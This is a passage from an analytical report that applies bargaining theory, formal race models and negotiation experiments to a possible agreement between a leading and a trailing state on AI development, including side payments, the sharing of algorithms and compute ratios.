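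Under the right conditions, one side can bring peace by offering the other a payment, and many different amounts would work. But the peace is never secure, because the proposer can always think of another offer to which the other side might plausibly react in a way that leaves the proposer better off. The proposer keeps whatever it doesn't pay, so one that values the prize highly is tempted to offer less. If the other side refuses, the proposer can still do well in the contest, because the other side doesn't know how much the proposer values the prize.

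A request works only if it equals the lowest value that the other side could place on the prize. If the payer could value the prize at anywhere from $50 billion to $100 billion, the request has to be $50 billion. A smaller request would leave money unclaimed, and some payers would refuse a larger one. Peace at this amount can be secure only if the range of values that the requester might place on the prize is no wider than $50 billion and a payer with the lowest value has nothing to gain from refusing.

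These results suggest that, for AI, it would be better for the trailing state to ask for a payment than for the leader to offer one. But asking for money in return for not racing looks like extortion, and the leader's government might find it harder to defend agreeing to such a request than making an offer itself. The model also has one side leave the contest entirely, whereas both states would probably keep developing AI under an agreement. A neutral mediator may be a better answer because, unlike either rival, the mediator gains nothing by proposing a lower payment. Lu and colleagues contrast their results with Zheng (2019), in which a mediator can secure peace with a range of proposals.

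### How a longer future delays agreement

Many scholars of international cooperation have argued that a longer future makes agreement more likely, because states that expect to deal with each other for decades have more to lose from cheating. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, showed that a longer future also gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms.

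In Fearon's model, two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt, then decide whether to keep it. Each deal favours one of them. Both lose out until they agree, and whichever gives in first gets the deal it likes less. Suppose the better deal is worth 1 a year to a state and the worse one 0, and each state loses 5 a year until they agree. If both discount future benefits by 10% a year, having the better deal forever is worth 10. A state will accept losing 5 a year for the chance to gain 10 only if its rival is likely enough to give in, which here means at a rate of 0.5 a year. Since either side might give in, the combined rate is 1 a year, so the stand-off lasts one year on average and about 63% of such disputes end within a year.

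Now let the states discount the future by only 2% a year. The prize grows to 50 while the yearly cost of waiting stays at 5, so the average delay rises to five years. The general formula is

average delay = (*x* − *y*) / *r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)],

where *x* and *y* are the yearly values of the better and worse deals, *r* is the discount rate, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two states' yearly costs of having no agreement. This is the longest average delay that the model allows. In other equilibria, one side may give in at the start.

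Trade talks offer some support. The Kennedy Round ended in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress expired. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let several deadlines pass while each waited for the other to concede on farm subsidies. Fearon finds similar reasoning in a 1955 memo by John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state. Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output forever, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power without getting much in return. An American official who expects the country's lead in chips to grow could make the same argument today.

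These cases illustrate the mechanism but are a weak test of it, because discount rates are hard to measure and talks are slow for many other reasons. Fearon also warns against concluding from such cases that terms matter more than enforcement. States seldom begin serious talks about a deal they think is unenforceable, so the negotiations scholars can study are mostly ones where enforcement looked possible.

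One remedy is a shorter agreement. If the parties fix the compute ratio for two years instead of indefinitely, they have less reason to spend a year negotiating over it. But they also have less reason to keep the deal, and each may spend the two years preparing for the next round of bargaining. Shortening the agreement would not help much if AI determines the balance of power within those two years, because the terms would still have lasting effects.

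A wider choice of deals might also help states settle. In many models, states reach agreement at once if they can propose any compromise and each knows how much the other values the possible terms. When that information is private, delay can persist, because a state may hold out to show that it can tolerate waiting.

### When power is shifting

*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both sides would like to rely on a rising state's promise not to exploit its future strength, but they know the promise would be worthless once that state was dominant. Fearon identified this as a commitment problem, and Powell worked out when it rules out any deal.

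If cooperation yields benefits worth 10 a year, and each year's benefits count for 90% as much as the previous year's, the whole stream is worth 100. A war or an all-out race would destroy a fifth of that, leaving 80. The leader is strong today and could expect to secure 60 of the 80, with 20 for the trailing state. The leader would therefore refuse any deal that gave it less than 60.

Next year, however, the trailing state will be strong enough to secure 50 by breaking the deal, so from then on it will not settle for less than 50. The leader can count on at most all 10 of this year's benefits plus the other 50 from next year, which is worth 45 today. That makes 55, so the leader prefers to act now. No division of this year's benefits could change that, because the leader already gets all of them. If the trailing state could secure only 40 next year, the leader could count on 10 + 54 = 64,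 and a deal would be possible.

Powell's general condition for a breakdown is

*δT*₁ − *T*₀ > *B* − (*T*₀ + *L*₀),

where *T*₀ and *T*₁ are what the trailing state could secure by force this year and next, *L*₀ is what the leader could secure this year, *B* is the value of all the benefits, and *δ* is the weight given to next year. The left side measures the shift in power, and the right side measures what the two states save by avoiding a contest. In the example, the shift is 0.9 × 50 − 20 = 25 and the saving is 100 − 80 = 20.

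The roles could easily be reversed. If the American lead in chips keeps growing and the United States is close to automating AI research, China has more to fear from waiting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that commitment problems of this kind contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligent AI. The danger depends on whether the weaker state can foresee the leader's jump in power and can prevent it without unacceptable losses. If it can do neither, it may have to accept whatever the leader offers.

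The two sides may also fail to agree if supremacy in AI is indivisible, meaning that only one state can have it. Fearon treated indivisible prizes as a separate cause of war, although he doubted that they were common. Powell replied that the states could hold a lottery for the prize. If each has an even chance of winning a race that destroys a fifth of the prize, each can expect 40% of the prize's value from racing and 50% from tossing a coin. The obstacle is then that the loser might not accept the result, which is again a commitment problem.

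### Concessions that cannot be taken back

In the example above, power shifts whatever the two sides agree, but a concession can also cause the shift. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states that bargain repeatedly over territory, where each piece of land makes its owner stronger in the next round. Fearon found that although every concession invites another demand, the states avoid war as long as small concessions cause only small changes in power. In each round, one state demands the most that the other would give up rather than fight.

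War becomes possible when a small piece of land, such as the far bank of a river, brings a sudden jump in strength. Powell later showed that the jump has to be fairly large if war destroys a fixed share of the benefits. When that share is a fifth, the land must raise the chance of victory by about 25 percentage points before war is certain.

Like territory, algorithms strengthen the recipient in the next negotiation. Publishing a method is also irreversible, whereas a state can sometimes retake land.

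This creates a commitment problem in the three-item package. The trailing state gains 2 if it honours the whole agreement, but 3 if it waits for the leader to publish its algorithms and then abandons the rest, because it keeps the algorithms. The leader then loses 1. A leader that foresees this will not publish first, so the package fails even though both sides prefer it to no deal.

Some methods would be more dangerous to share than others. A trailing state with a ninth of the leader's compute probably couldn't overtake it by copying ordinary efficiency improvements, but it might with a method that let AI systems do most of the work of AI researchers. The leader could instead offer access to models that run in its own data centres, which it could switch off if the other side cheated. The trailing state would value this access less, because the leader could also switch it off for other reasons.

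### Exchange in stages

Schelling suggested dealing with such problems by splitting an exchange into small steps. Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second is tempted to keep the money. If they instead divide the million into many small contributions and take turns, neither risks more than one contribution at a time, and both have a reason to continue, since cheating would end the series.

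The leader could likewise publish its methods in ten equal instalments, one after each period in which the trailing state respects the compute ratio. If the trailing state left after the first instalment, it would have algorithms worth only 0.3, whereas it could gain 2 by completing the exchange.

After the tenth instalment, however, the leader would have nothing left to withhold, and the trailing state might leave. The leader therefore has a reason not to publish the tenth. That gives the trailing state a reason to leave after the ninth, and so on back to the first. Fearon notes that this unravelling can disappear if the parties don't know which period will be the last. A standing duty to publish new methods would have no obvious last period, because laboratories keep inventing more of them.

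Staging works less well if the concession doesn't divide into small parts. One idea may account for most of a new training method's value, and the stage containing it would be nearly as risky as publishing everything at once. The two sides' contributions also differ in how long they last. If the trailing state leaves after six of ten instalments, it keeps six-tenths of the algorithms permanently, whereas the leader has received only a few months or years of restraint. The leader could ask for something equally permanent in return for each instalment, such as a delivery of rare earths or the destruction of some chips.

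Each side must also be able to tell whether the other has done its part. A shipment of rare earths is easy to weigh, but it is hard to know whether a laboratory has published its best method or its third best. The trailing state could test each method before taking the next step, though this would slow the exchange. AI may also advance so fast that the early instalments are out of date before the two sides have built much trust.

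### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

So far, this section has treated each side as caring only about its own gain. Rivals may also care about relative gains, because the state that gains more may later be able to threaten the other. A simple model subtracts a fraction *k* of the rival's gain from each side's own gain.

The three-item package gives the leader 1 and the trailing state 2. If *k* is 0.3, the leader values the package at 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4. If *k* is 0.5, the package is worth nothing to the leader, and at any higher value the leader refuses it, even though it would be better off in absolute terms. The trailing state could make the deal acceptable by paying the leader 0.5, since both would accept an even split at any *k* below 1. Each side needs at least 3*k*/(1 + *k*) of the joint gain of 3, so when *k* is 0.5, the leader's share has to be between 1 and 2. When *k* reaches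 1, each side can gain only at the other's expense, so no deal improves on the disagreement point for both.

Side payments also become more expensive, because a payer who gives its rival 1 loses 1 + *k*. Publishing algorithms gives the trailing state 3, and the leader's loss from it rises from 1 to 2.5 when *k* is 0.5. The leader would lose 4.5 by giving the trailing state the same benefit in cash, so publishing is still the less expensive way to pay.

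Political scientists debated in the 1980s and 1990s how often states refuse to cooperate because a rival would gain more. Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that this concern matters much less when there are many states, because a state that turns down good deals for fear of one rival falls behind all the others. His argument offers little reassurance about AI, since the United States and China have most of the world's AI compute.

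Robert Powell replied, also in 1991, that states need not care about relative gains for their own sake. They worry when a rival could use its gains to attack or coerce them, so how much a state would lose by using force is crucial. War between two nuclear powers would be ruinous, which suggests that ordinary commercial gains shouldn't prevent a deal. Gains in AI might prevent one if AI let a state attack with smaller losses to itself, for example by disabling a rival's computer networks.

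Fearon classifies the fear of a rival's gains as a commitment problem, since the fear would disappear if the rival could credibly promise not to exploit them. He also criticises the evidence scholars usually cite from trade negotiations, because governments in those cases bargained hard for a bigger share but there is little sign that they feared military threats or economic extortion. The fear is more plausible in AI, where both governments see military uses for the technology.

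A payer can reduce the risk by choosing payments that are hard to turn into power, such as medicines or easier access to its market for consumer goods. It can't remove the risk, because a government that receives free medicines can spend the money it saves on chips.

### Ratification at home

Negotiators also have to satisfy people in their own countries. In 1988, Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a government bargains at the same time with other governments and with its own legislature, industries and voters. The deals that these domestic groups would approve make up the country's win-set. An agreement is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

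The two governments in the earlier example would accept any compute ratio between 5 and 9. If the US Senate would approve nothing below 8, the overlap shrinks to between 8 and 9. This helps the American negotiators, who can now truthfully say that they cannot accept 7. But if powerful groups in China will accept nothing above 7, no deal is possible. In one of Putnam's examples, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements before the Falklands War of 1982, but these failed for domestic reasons.

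Schelling had noticed the advantage of a small win-set three decades earlier. He wrote that American negotiators were in a stronger position when a law limited what they could concede and Congress would not meet in time to change it. He added that democratic and totalitarian governments might differ in their ability to bind themselves this way. An American president can point to the Senate, where a treaty needs two-thirds of the votes. China has no comparably independent legislature, so American negotiators would find it harder to judge whether a Chinese claim about domestic opposition was true.

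Secret talks can help, because people at home cannot count the concessions if they do not know the opening positions. Schelling thought that two sides that both feared a stalemate might agree to keep their talks secret. But they could not hide the terms from a legislature that had to approve them. Governments can also compensate domestic groups that would lose from the agreement, as in the earlier example of payments to AI laboratories.

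Compensation is harder to arrange when whoever has to sign would lose from the deal. Powell shows how a government can prefer conflict because it improves its chances of staying in power, and the same logic can apply to signing an agreement. Suppose a deal is worth 10 to a country and no deal is worth 8. Whoever is in power gets 70% of this value, and the opposition gets the rest. The government has a 50% chance of keeping power if it signs and a 90% chance if it refuses. Signing gives it 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 3 = 5 on average, whereas refusing gives it 0.9 × 5.6 + 0.1 × 2.4 = 5.28, so it refuses. The opposition would promise the government a larger share after a change of power, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once in office.

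## Formal models: when a state in the lead would sign

Formal models of AI races are attempts to estimate each side's fallback, meaning what it can expect without an agreement, which bargaining theory takes as given. They reduce the race to a few variables, such as each side's chance of winning and the chance that the race ends in disaster for both, and calculate each side's expected payoff from racing. That payoff is the side's reservation value, the least it would accept in a deal, so the same models can show whether the leader would sign an agreement and how much the other side might have to offer.

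The best-known early model (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) does not include an agreement. Each team decides once how much safety to give up for speed, and the danger can grow when teams know more about their rivals' progress. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) object that a model with a single decision cannot show whether the threat of a renewed race would keep the parties in a deal. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes how later researchers added rewards, sanctions and changes in the cost of compute. Models in which the leading and trailing states can trade something still seem to be rare.

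### A test for joining

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mostly discuss devices on AI chips that could prove to other countries what the chips were doing. In an appendix, they ask whether two rival powers would keep to an agreement that relied on such devices. Their model has four quantities:

- An equal agreement is worth 1 to each side. It keeps the present rough balance of power and avoids the shared danger.
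- U(W) is the value of winning the race. If U(W) is 2, winning is worth twice as much as the agreement.
- P(doom) is the chance that an unrestricted race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a loss of control over AI or a destructive war.
- P(W) is a state's chance of winning the race if there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0, so racing is worth U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W). A state prefers the agreement if this is less than 1. The same test applies to a state considering cheating, where P(W) is its chance of winning after a head start, and to a state deciding whether to join, where P(W) is its chance of winning from its current position.

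As an example, Aarne and Petrie set U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1. A state then prefers the agreement unless its chance of winning is above 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74. Their starting point for P(doom) is a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. They go higher because an uncoordinated race should be more dangerous than the average future. The value of U(W) is less certain. They chose a number between that of a state that only wants to keep what it has (near 1) and that of a state that values each extra piece of territory or wealth as much as the last (2 to 10). Raising U(W) to 2 lowers the threshold from 0.74 to 0.56.

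The appendix also gives the wrong formula for the level of P(doom) above which a state prefers the agreement to racing, however good its chances of winning. It gives 1/U(W), but the correct formula is 1 − 1/U(W), which follows from the paper's own inequality when a state is certain to win and P(W) is therefore 1. The two formulas agree only when U(W) is 2. When U(W) is 1.5, the appendix's formula greatly overstates the threshold, giving 67% instead of 33%. For a very ambitious state with a U(W) of 4, it understates the threshold, giving 25% instead of 75%.

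### What the leader could ask for

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a leading state with an 80% chance of winning might still join an agreement, and that the trailing state could offer concessions if it would not. They don't calculate how large these concessions would be. The figures that follow are new calculations from their formula.

At the example values, 80% is above the threshold of 74%, so the leader would refuse an equal agreement. Its reservation value is 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, and an equal agreement is worth only 1 to it, so a concession worth 0.08 to the leader would be enough for it to sign. The trailing state's reservation value is 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. It gains 0.73 from an equal agreement, so it would still be much better off after making the concession. If P(doom) is above about 0.17, the leader's reservation value falls below 1 and it would sign without any concession.

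Suppose next that the agreement is worth 2 in total and that the parties can divide it freely. The leader needs at least 1.08 and the trailing state at least 0.27, so the leader's share can be anywhere from 1.08 to 1.73. The Nash rule would give the leader about 1.4, a concession of 0.4, which is five times the 0.08 it needs to sign. A leader that knew these numbers would be unlikely to accept only 0.08.

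The top of that range is suspect, because an agreement should not be worth more to the leader than the 1.5 it would get from winning outright. One fix is to have the two sides divide a fixed stock of benefits, where a share *s* is worth 2.5*s* − *s*² to whoever holds it. Half is then worth 1 and the whole is worth 1.5, as in the original example. To sign, the leader needs about 56% of the stock and the trailing state about 11%, so the leader's share can be anything from 56% to 89%, which still leaves a third of the benefits to bargain over.

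If the states can divide the benefits of an agreement freely, the leader's odds of winning shift the bargaining range but do not change its width, which is 2 − U(W) × (1 − P(doom)), or 0.65 here. The leader's share could run from 0.675 to 1.325 at even odds, and from about 1.28 to 1.93 at 95%. A lead that large rules out an equal split, but the states could still agree on an unequal one as long as the trailing state has something to give.

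If the two sides value winning highly enough, no agreement can satisfy them both. With U(W) at 3 and P(doom) at 0.1, the race is worth 2.7 to the two sides together, while an agreement is worth at most 2. P(doom) would have to be above a third for any division to work.

### When the sides disagree about the danger

The calculation assumed that both governments put P(doom) at 10%, but they may well not, and each will bargain on its own estimate. The table keeps U(W) at 1.5 and the leader's chance of winning at 80%.

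| Leader's P(doom) | Trailing state's P(doom) | Leader's minimum | Trailing state's minimum | Possible shares for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.08 | 0.27 | 1.08 to 1.73 |
| 2% | 30% | 1.18 | 0.21 | 1.18 to 1.79 |
| 30% | 2% | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.84 to 1.71 |

Every row has a bargaining range, and at these values one would exist whatever the two sides believed about the danger. Their beliefs affect which side has to concede. A state that thinks racing is fairly safe expects more from racing, so it can demand more in an agreement. The leader's estimate of the danger matters four times as much as the trailing state's, because it applies to a prize that the leader is four times as likely to win. Evidence that raised the leader's estimate from 10% to 17% would have the same effect as the concession of 0.08. A trailing state that wants an agreement should therefore want joint research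 into the dangers. But both governments have a reason to sound less worried than they are, which adds to the problem of private information.

Disagreement about who would win is a bigger obstacle to a deal. If each side thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each needs 1.08 to sign, for a total of 2.16, but there is only 2 to share. At these values, a deal is possible only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to less than about 148%.

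### Technology in return for restraint

In the calculation above, the trailing state pays the leader. Stafford and Trager instead study a bargain in which the leader shares technology and the trailing state stops racing in return. Their preliminary draft takes its title from the International Atomic Energy Agency and treats the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent.

Two states play a game over many periods, and one starts ahead. Each period runs as follows:

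1. Each state decides whether to pay for research.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery, which adds one unit to its stock of AI knowledge. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.
3. Any discovery may turn out to complete "transformative AI". Nobody knows in advance how many discoveries this will take. The state that gets there first receives a lasting benefit, the other bears a lasting cost, and the race is over.
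4. If the race is not over, the state that is ahead decides how much of its knowledge to share.

The two states split the everyday benefits of knowledge that both have. The leader keeps all the benefits of knowledge that only it has, so it loses some of them by sharing that knowledge.

Under the bargain, the leader hands over one unit of older knowledge each time it discovers a new one, and the trailing state does no research. The gap between them stays the same, so the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, while the trailing state gets a growing stock of knowledge without having to develop it. Joint risk falls because only one state is trying out new technology, which halves the expected number of accidents in each period, and because the trailing state receives methods that the leader has already tested. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing permanently.

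Whether both sides accept a deal depends heavily on the gap between them. In one of Stafford and Trager's computed examples, a trailing state that is one unit behind refuses because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader. At a gap of two units, both accept. At three or more, the leader refuses because it expects to win anyway and would rather keep its discoveries. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when everyday AI advances are valuable enough that even a state far behind would keep doing research. If those advances are worth less, a state that has fallen far enough behind stays out of the race, sometimes without being offered anything. If they are worth too much, both states race whatever the gap.

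Less intuitively, higher stakes can help the states reach a deal. In the example above, losing the race to transformative AI costs a state four times as much per period as doing research. When Stafford and Trager lower the cost of losing to match the cost of research, the trailing state would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would accept it at none, because it has too little to fear from losing.

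The same logic explains why cash sometimes fails where technology works. A leader that pays cash keeps its discoveries, so its lead grows. Once the lead is large enough, the trailing state is no longer a threat and the leader stops paying. Both sides foresee this, so the trailing state has no reason to cooperate just before the payments end, the leader has no reason to pay then, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier payment. A single large payment also fails, because the trailing state could take it and carry on as before. Sharing technology keeps the trailing state close enough to remain a threat, so the leader continues to have a reason to honour the deal. In other cases, only cash works. Technology does better when ordinary discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is a long way off.

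A bargain is still possible for some parameter values when information is imperfect. One extension lets the trailing state do research in secret, and another lets the leader hide its discoveries. In the second, the leader shares one unit on a fixed schedule. The deal may then collapse through bad luck, because the trailing state cannot tell a leader that has discovered nothing for a while from one that is cheating.

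The model has two large gaps as a guide to trading algorithms for a compute advantage. First, the leader accepts no restraint and continues towards transformative AI, so it can still cause accidents by itself. Second, the model leaves out compute. Both states make discoveries at the same rate, so the model cannot show how much more technology the leader could share if a fixed compute ratio protected its lead. The condition that transformative AI is far away also looks doubtful, because AI systems already help to build their successors.

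### Which side needs paying

Recent models differ on which state is reluctant to sign. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every economically relevant field. Each of two states chooses either to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or to pause and develop safely. Each state values a safe victory at 1. Unlike Aarne and Petrie, Roussel and colleagues give defeat and catastrophe separate values, and the harm from catastrophe can exceed the value of victory.

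If the winner takes everything and there is moderate uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, their formula says that a state will match its rival's pause when

cost of catastrophe > 3.5 × (rival's chance of winning) − 1.

For a leader with an 80% chance of winning, the right side is negative, so the leader would pause even if a catastrophe did no harm. The trailing state would pause only if a catastrophe were at least 1.8 times as bad as victory is good. Roussel and colleagues call the case where the leader pauses and the trailing state races "Subversion".

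This result reverses Aarne and Petrie's because the two agreements treat the lead differently. An equal agreement removes the leader's advantage, whereas a mutual pause preserves it, since the leader still has an 80% chance of winning when development resumes. The side whose prospects the terms worsen needs compensation. That is likely to be the leader if the parties equalise compute, and the trailing state if they freeze the compute ratio, in which case the leader could sensibly offer published algorithms.

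Roussel and colleagues do not include payments, but their formula is easy to extend. Suppose a catastrophe is exactly as bad as a safe victory is good. The trailing state can expect 0.20 if both pause and 0.24 if it races alone. The leader can expect 0.80 if both pause and 0.60 if it pauses alone. A side payment from the leader worth between 0.04 and 0.20 would therefore make a mutual pause better for both than the leader pausing alone. Again, the range is several times larger than the smallest payment that would work.

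*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause that the leader and the trailing state pay to monitor. Each will spend no more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement, so the state that gains less sets the limit. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a state that cheats later can catch up faster, and deterring it takes more monitoring. In the main example, the necessary monitoring becomes too expensive after 18.9 months.

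That example assumes that an open race would leave each state with half of the strategic control. If the leader would get 55%, the agreement lasts only 10.8 months, and at 60% it lasts 2.9 months. The trailing state gains less from preserving a division that gives it the smaller share, so it has more reason to cheat.

Gan's model has no side payments either, but adding them would make the agreement last much longer. In the 60% case, the leader gains 1.62 from cooperating and the trailing state 1.38, before the cost of monitoring. If the leader paid 0.12 at the end of the pause, on condition that the trailing state had complied, each would gain 1.50. By Gan's formulas, the agreement would then last about 11 months instead of 3. This payment is about 4% of what the agreement is worth to the leader. Larger payments would extend the agreement further, up to the point where the leader had too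 much reason to cheat.

Paying the trailing state in chips would undermine the agreement. In Gan's calibration, a trailing state with relatively little compute needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader. If it had as much compute as the leader and were still six months behind, it would need only 4.4 months, and the agreement could not start without cheaper monitoring. Sharing every method at once carries a similar danger, because a state with equal capability pulls ahead as soon as it cheats. This supports Stafford and Trager's idea of sharing older knowledge and keeping the gap constant. Joint work on safety does not have this drawback. If the trailing state verifiably matches the leader's safety research, the agreement in Gan's main example lasts 25.5 months.

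### Sharing the prize afterwards

Abraham and colleagues leave the leader out and study two equal countries. Each chooses a baseline or an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence, AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The first to arrive gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c* for the extra danger. A country on the baseline path has a chance *x*, below one half, of beating a rival that accelerates. Accelerating against a cautious rival then pays if

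(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If each country prefers to accelerate whatever the other does, both will accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma. If each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does, mutual caution is stable, but so is mutual acceleration, and the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to hold back. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence is the second kind of problem, because a technology powerful enough to be worth racing for would also make the race extremely dangerous.

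The inequality also suggests a kind of payment that Abraham and colleagues do not analyse. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2, *x* is 0.2 and *c* is 2. The left side is 2.4, so both countries race. If they agree in advance that the winner will give 1 to the loser, the prizes become 9 and 3, the left side falls to 1.8, and neither gains by accelerating against a cautious rival. A modest transfer can be enough because it narrows the gap between first and second place by twice its size. But the agreement has a commitment problem, since nobody could force the winner to pay. Providing access or technology during the race would be more believable than promising to pay afterwards.

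In the repeated version, countries earn returns from ordinary AI while they wait. Cooperation is easier if steady development yields better returns than a dash for general intelligence, and if general intelligence is unlikely to arrive in any given round. The second condition resembles Stafford and Trager's requirement that the final breakthrough be distant. Both suggest that a bargain of this kind is easier to make early.

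### How much depends on the assumptions

Aarne and Petrie admit that a state would probably rather lose to human rivals than to uncontrolled machines. If defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the leader's reservation value in the 80% example rises from 1.08 to 1.13, and the trailing state's rises from 0.27 to 0.49. The leader's share must then lie between 1.13 and 1.51, a range a little over half as wide as before. If defeat were worth more than about 0.72, no share would be acceptable to both states.

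In the models by Abraham and colleagues and by Roussel and colleagues, a milder defeat makes restraint easier, not harder. Their agreements only slow the race, so one state still comes second, and a state will hold back more readily if second place is tolerable. Aarne and Petrie's agreement replaces the race, so a milder defeat only makes refusing to sign more attractive. Whether a leading state should promise to be generous in victory therefore depends on whether the agreement is a pause or a permanent settlement.

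Another difficulty is that P(doom) may depend on the size of the lead. Aarne and Petrie note that a state sure of winning could slow down and take more care. A commanding lead might therefore reduce the danger as well as raise the chance of victory, and both effects would increase what the leader would demand in return for signing.

Most of the models imply that greater danger favours agreement. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative existential risk to games between the United States and China could create the conditions for cooperation. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, get a similar result for two firms. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium they find. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both possible, and at high risk their racing equilibrium disappears.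 Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

In Gan's model, the threat to resume racing does not deter cheating when a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, because the trailing state knows the leader would rather stay paused than respond. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. Extreme danger can therefore make both governments want an agreement while removing the usual means of enforcing it.

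The governments in these games also know more than real ones do. Fudenberg and Koh show that restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide new capabilities until it releases them, because it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In a companion model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm suspects that the other is a type that will never stop. If they trust each other too little, both race until disaster strikes. Faster detection does not always help, since it can encourage each firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. If states behave the same way, a side payment might be useful partly because a leader that gives up something valuable shows that it is not the type that never stops.

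Some models leave shared danger out of the payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) counts only relative gains. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so pausing alone always makes a state less secure. But if the multiple is 1, an agreement to make matched reductions in capability leaves both states as secure as before, so they give up no security for any improvement in safety.

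Finally, nearly all of these models treat a state as one actor, although companies with their own incentives do most of the research. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), laboratories that pledge to slow down together would each gain by speeding up again. A payment from one government to another doesn't change these incentives. The leader's government could accept a concession worth 0.08 and still have to impose rules on its own laboratories, which would receive none of it.

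## Experiments and simulated negotiations

The formal models above calculate what rational players would do. Experimenters have people or AI systems play similar games and change one condition at a time, which nobody can do with governments. But the players are usually students competing for a few dollars, and they can do only what the rules allow.

### Private information and costly delay

Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher (1991), in *An Experimental Analysis of Strikes in Bargaining Games with One-Sided Private Information*, had pairs of people bargain over how to divide a sum of money when one knew the amount and the other knew only the probabilities of the possible amounts. A failure to agree counted as a strike.

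The uninformed player faces the trade-off between risk and return that Powell described. Suppose the sum is equally likely to be $2 or $6. The player can safely ask for just under $2, or ask for just under $6, which brings in about $3 on average but causes a strike whenever the sum is $2. If the larger sum were only $3, asking for just under $3 would bring in about $1.50 on average, and the safe request would be better.

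Forsythe and colleagues compared two kinds of bargaining game in which one player had private information and could lie about it. Because of this, even the best possible arrangement might involve some strikes in the first kind of game, but it would involve none in the second. This difference did much to explain when strikes happened. The players varied a lot in their generosity and appetite for risk, and although the theory ignores this variation, its main conclusions seemed to hold. This suggests that uncertainty about the value of an AI agreement does the most damage when the possible values are far apart.

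Bargainers may delay agreement even when neither side has private information. In *Bargaining and the Joint-Cost Theory of Strikes*, Sopher (1990) had people with complete information bargain over a sum that shrank each period. Strikes were still frequent, and they did not disappear over time. The results gave some support to the joint-cost theory, which predicts fewer strikes when the total cost to the two sides is higher. If the danger from AI grows while governments negotiate, delay should become less attractive to both sides, but they may still delay, as many of Sopher's players did while their money shrank.

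### Missing terms that both sides prefer

Negotiators can also reach a deal but miss one that both sides would prefer. In *Lose–Lose Agreements in Interdependent Decision Making*, Thompson and Hrebec (1996) pooled 32 studies with more than 5,000 participants. Many of the negotiations included an issue on which the two sides wanted the same thing without knowing it. Negotiators missed this about half the time, and in about a fifth of cases they settled on terms that both sides liked less.

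Negotiators can fail to secure something both sides want when they assume that whatever the other side wants must be bad for them. This could easily happen between the United States and China. Both might want a hotline for AI accidents, for example, but if each treats it as a favour to the other, they may trade it away or drop it. Governments have specialists and months to prepare, unlike a student in an experiment with a one-page briefing, but they also have more reason to hide what they want.

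### When power is about to shift

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) tested Fearon's explanation of why a state might fight before its rival grows stronger. In each period, player A offers player B a share of a dollar. If B refuses, both pay 20 cents and a lottery gives one of them the whole dollar in that period and every later one. B has a 70% chance of winning the lottery in the first period but only 30% from the second on. After each period, the game has a 70% chance of continuing in one version and a 30% chance in the other.

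When the future is long, refusing at once is worth $2.13 to B on average. Accepting is worth at most $1.56, even if A gives up the whole first dollar, because A will take most of the money once it is strong. So B should refuse any first offer. When the future is short, refusing is worth only $0.80, and an offer of 73 cents is just enough for B to accept.

Tingley recruited 36 students for each version, in groups of 12. Each student played everyone else in the group once, and then the whole round was repeated. B rejected the following shares of first offers:

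| | Long future | Short future |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first round | 54% | 55% |
| All offers, second round | 63% | 51% |
| Offers of 70 cents or more, first round | 43% | 24% |
| Offers of 70 cents or more, second round | 61% | 35% |

A longer future led to more refusals, mainly of generous offers. Across all offers, there was no real difference in the first round, and the difference in the second could be due to chance (p = 0.08, one-sided test).

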